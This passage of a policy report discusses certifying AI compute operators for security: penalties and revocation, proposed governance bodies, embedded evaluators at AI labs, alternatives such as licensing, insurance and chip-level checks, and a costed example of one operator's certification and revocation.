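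Once an operator is approved, a customer's ability to leave it depends mainly on whether other operators have free chips. Moving the data is quick by comparison, since five petabytes of training data would take about five days to copy over a 100-gigabit connection. A well-protected site could be harder to leave, because a cap on outgoing data slows customers as well as thieves. Sites with such limits need an approved way to send out encrypted drives, and customers should rehearse it.

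Idle chips are scarcer. If other certified operators had 400,000 chips with 4% idle, they could absorb 16,000 chips' worth of work from a removed operator. That would cover a small neocloud's customers but not those of a site with 100,000 chips. The program should estimate idle capacity every quarter and identify the operators it could not realistically remove. Those operators need closer monitoring because the threat of removal doesn't work on them.

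No program could credibly threaten to expel a hyperscaler such as Microsoft. Certifying individual sites helps because the program could credibly threaten to remove one of the company's data centers.

Revocation could also bankrupt an operator that has borrowed to buy its chips. A bankrupt operator may lay off guards and engineers while customers' data is still on its machines. Loan agreements could let the lender bring in another certified operator to run the site, much as regulators sometimes transfer a failing bank to a healthy one. Customers could then stay at the same site.

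Smaller penalties would give the program something to use before revocation:

- a public mark on the listing for a missed notice or a late report
- a daily charge against a deposit that the operator paid when it joined
- a ban on new customers
- a return to the entry tier, with its limits
- revocation for one site, with a fixed period for customers to leave
- revocation for the whole company.

The daily charge resembles a fine in a bill from Senator Mark Warner, under which AI developers would pay at least $100,000 a day for withholding models from government testers. Developers would first have seven days to comply, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

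People who depend on an operator should not decide whether it gets or keeps its certification. A compute program could also copy the validated end user program's rule that removal takes fewer votes than approval. The compute program should publish the grounds for removal in advance and exclude foreign policy from them, so that operators don't lose approval for reasons unrelated to their conduct, as Samsung and SK hynix did in China.

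Finally, the program has to announce what action it took. As of December 2026, FedRAMP had still not done so for its ten silent services. A published record of small penalties, imposed on schedule, would convince operators more than a severe penalty the program has never used.

### Published proposals

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven US security programs and outlines several ways to oversee AI developers. Most of it also applies to operators.

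Mitch and colleagues' government-enforced version would need a new law and a new institute in the Commerce Department, with inspections, government penetration tests and the power to suspend a company's operations. They expect it to achieve the most security at the highest cost to industry. Extending FedRAMP to developers that sell to the government would burden industry less but cover only those companies. An industry consortium would use outside audits, a review committee and a public registry. Mitch and colleagues rate it below the other two on both security and compliance, because companies could stay out and strict rules might drive them away.

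The ranking could be different for operators than for developers. Most neoclouds have no federal customers, so a FedRAMP extension would not reach them. A consortium might work better for operators because an operator may depend on a few labs that would lose a great deal from theft, and those labs could refuse to rent from uncertified sites. Developers have millions of users, who rarely ask about security.

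The main uncertainty is whether customers would refuse to use uncertified operators while chips are scarce. rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* suggests they would not. It calls weak security a market failure, because a company that spends enough to stop China's best state-backed hackers risks falling behind its rivals. It proposes a federal program to speed up data center construction in chosen regions. The government could make certification a condition of building there, which would give operators a reason to pay for stronger security.

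A tax benefit could do the same. Another of Warner's bills would deny AI data centers a faster tax write-off unless they hold a high rating under LEED, a private certification for green buildings, or an approved equivalent. A similar rule could require a security certificate instead. King & Spalding doubts that the bills will pass in this Congress.

Leading AI companies have proposed a body like FINRA, the private organization that regulates US securities brokers under government supervision. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, so expulsion is a serious penalty. A similar body for compute would solve the consortium's participation problem while keeping industry expertise and funding, but Congress would probably have to make membership compulsory.

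### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving outsiders standing access to its systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. Instead, it lets staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine the material and publish their conclusions.

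Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic compares the METR employees to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee.

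OpenAI followed in November with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised access like an employee's, but researchers told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the program was much narrower. Evaluators can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and they cannot read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

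Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its six-week pilot in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

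The case for standing access is that many risks lie in a company's daily procedures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose earlier in development. The same argument applies to operators. A yearly assessor missed the important facts about Microsoft's escorts, but a resident inspector could have joined some of the maintenance calls.

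A shared data center holds several customers' secrets, so a resident inspector should see the operator's logs, staff records and machines, but not the customers' models. The inspector would also be another insider who needs vetting. If two inspectors cost $600,000 a year, that is $30 per chip per year at a site with 20,000 chips and $600 at a site with 1,000, so unannounced visits make more sense for small sites.

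Both labs chose their own evaluators, and funding is unsettled. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that companies have provided access and model usage. A nonprofit can assess a few labs without payment, but probably not 150 data centers. A program that pays inspectors from a shared fund and moves them between sites every year or two would depend less on voluntary funding and unpaid work.

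### Alternatives to certification

**Government licensing** would reach operators that a voluntary program never sees, including those with something to hide. A government can also use secret intelligence about attackers and legally force a site to close. These advantages matter most for the most dangerous models, where one careless operator could harm people who never agreed to the risk. But a licensing office can develop the same queues as FedRAMP, and its decisions may depend on diplomacy, as they could under the validated end user program. A lighter version could follow Warner's model-testing bill, which would require that the government get access but give it no power to block a release. Inspectors could similarly have the right to enter large data centers without operators needing a license.

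Labs can set security terms in their own contracts with compute operators without a new institution. A lab knows what its weights are worth, can demand audits and two-person approval immediately, and can move its work if the operator breaks the terms. The largest labs probably have enough bargaining power to get stricter terms than any general standard would contain, but small labs don't. Separate checks also duplicate work, because 20 labs that each examine 100 operators would carry out 2,000 reviews, while a shared program would need 100. Labs could use a certificate as the minimum and negotiate only the additional terms.

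An insurer has a stronger financial reason than an assessor to judge a site's security accurately, because the insurer pays for the loss if the site fails, while the assessor still gets its fee. An insurer can also raise premiums gradually as security slips, which avoids the all-or-nothing choice of revoking a certificate. Suppose a policy pays $200 million if someone steals a customer's weights, and the chance is 2% a year. The expected loss is $4 million a year, so controls that halve the risk are worth $2 million a year. That 2% is hard to estimate because serious thefts are rare and companies don't always disclose them. Premiums also won't reflect harm to the public unless the law makes the operator or the lab liable for it. Insurers could start by using certificates and incident reports to set prices.

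Checks built into chips would reduce how much the operator has to be trusted. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, makes this case for confidential computing in foreign data centers, where a local operator or government may control the machines. This protection doesn't depend on an inspector's diligence, and it works continuously at every site with the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, describes today's tools as a patchwork. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, by Ammann and Dalrymple, proposes a publicly funded, open research program to improve them. Even very good chips can't stop an operator from cutting off a customer, and physical attacks remain a risk. Better hardware would make a certificate shorter and cheaper, and the certificate would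 focus more on physical tampering and reliability.

### One operator from entry to revocation

The figures in this example are assumptions. An operator owns 20,000 chips at one site, which cost $800 million. It rents out an average of 16,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each, which brings in about $29 million a month. Customers that require certification want 12,000 chips.

| Month | What happens | Cost to the operator |
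|---|---|---|
| 0 | Applies for the entry tier with a SOC 2 report and a list of chips | $100,000 |
| 2 | Enters the entry tier, with a limit of 5,000 chips for customers that require certification | See below |
| 2 to 12 | Separates its management network, adds guards and vets staff | $2 million |
| 12 to 14 | An assigned assessor tests the site | $500,000 |
| 17 | Reaches the full tier after a 90-day review | $1 million a year in upkeep |
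| 24 | Takes six days to answer an emergency notice with a two-day deadline | $50,000 |
| 30 | A thief copies a customer's checkpoint | Legal and repair costs |
| 30 to 32 | A different assessor examines the site | $300,000 |
| 33 | The program proposes revocation | See below |

Reaching the full tier costs $2.6 million, about 0.3% of the price of the chips. The entry limit costs more, because for 15 months the operator has to rent 7,000 chips to other customers, who pay 25 cents less per chip-hour. The operator loses about $1.3 million a month, or $19 million in total, so it has a strong reason to finish quickly. The program's own deadline also matters, because the operator loses the same amount for each month of official delay.

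The operator misses the test notice because its security contact has left the company. The program marks the operator's public listing, requires a new contact within a week and sends another test without warning. The operator passes, and the mark stays on the listing for a year.

Six months later, a thief uses a stolen password to enter the management network. The customer sees in its own logs that a checkpoint was copied and tells the operator, which waits nine days to inform the program even though the rules allow three. The same day it learns of the theft, the program bars the operator from taking new customers. The new assessor finds that engineers had reconnected the management network to the office network soon after approval, while the monthly reports still described it as separate.

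The program proposes revocation because of the false reports and the delay, not because of the theft alone. The operator has 30 days to respond. Repairs would cost about $3 million, while losing the certified business on 12,000 chips would cost $22 million a month. The remaining customers would bring in $7 million a month, and loan payments are $15 million. If the operator can't prove that it has fixed the network and replaced the managers responsible, the lender has good reason to bring in another certified company to run the site.

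Customers that prefer to leave have 90 days to do so. Other certified operators have 16,000 idle chips, enough to take on all 12,000 chips' worth of work. The operator therefore knows that the program can carry out its threat.

The same failure at a site five times larger would be much harder to punish. Customers would need 60,000 chips, and only 16,000 would be free. If other operators added 5,000 certified chips a month, it would take about nine months to move everyone. The program would have to revoke the certificate one hall at a time, starting with the halls that hold the weights that would do the most damage if stolen, and put resident inspectors in the halls that were still running.
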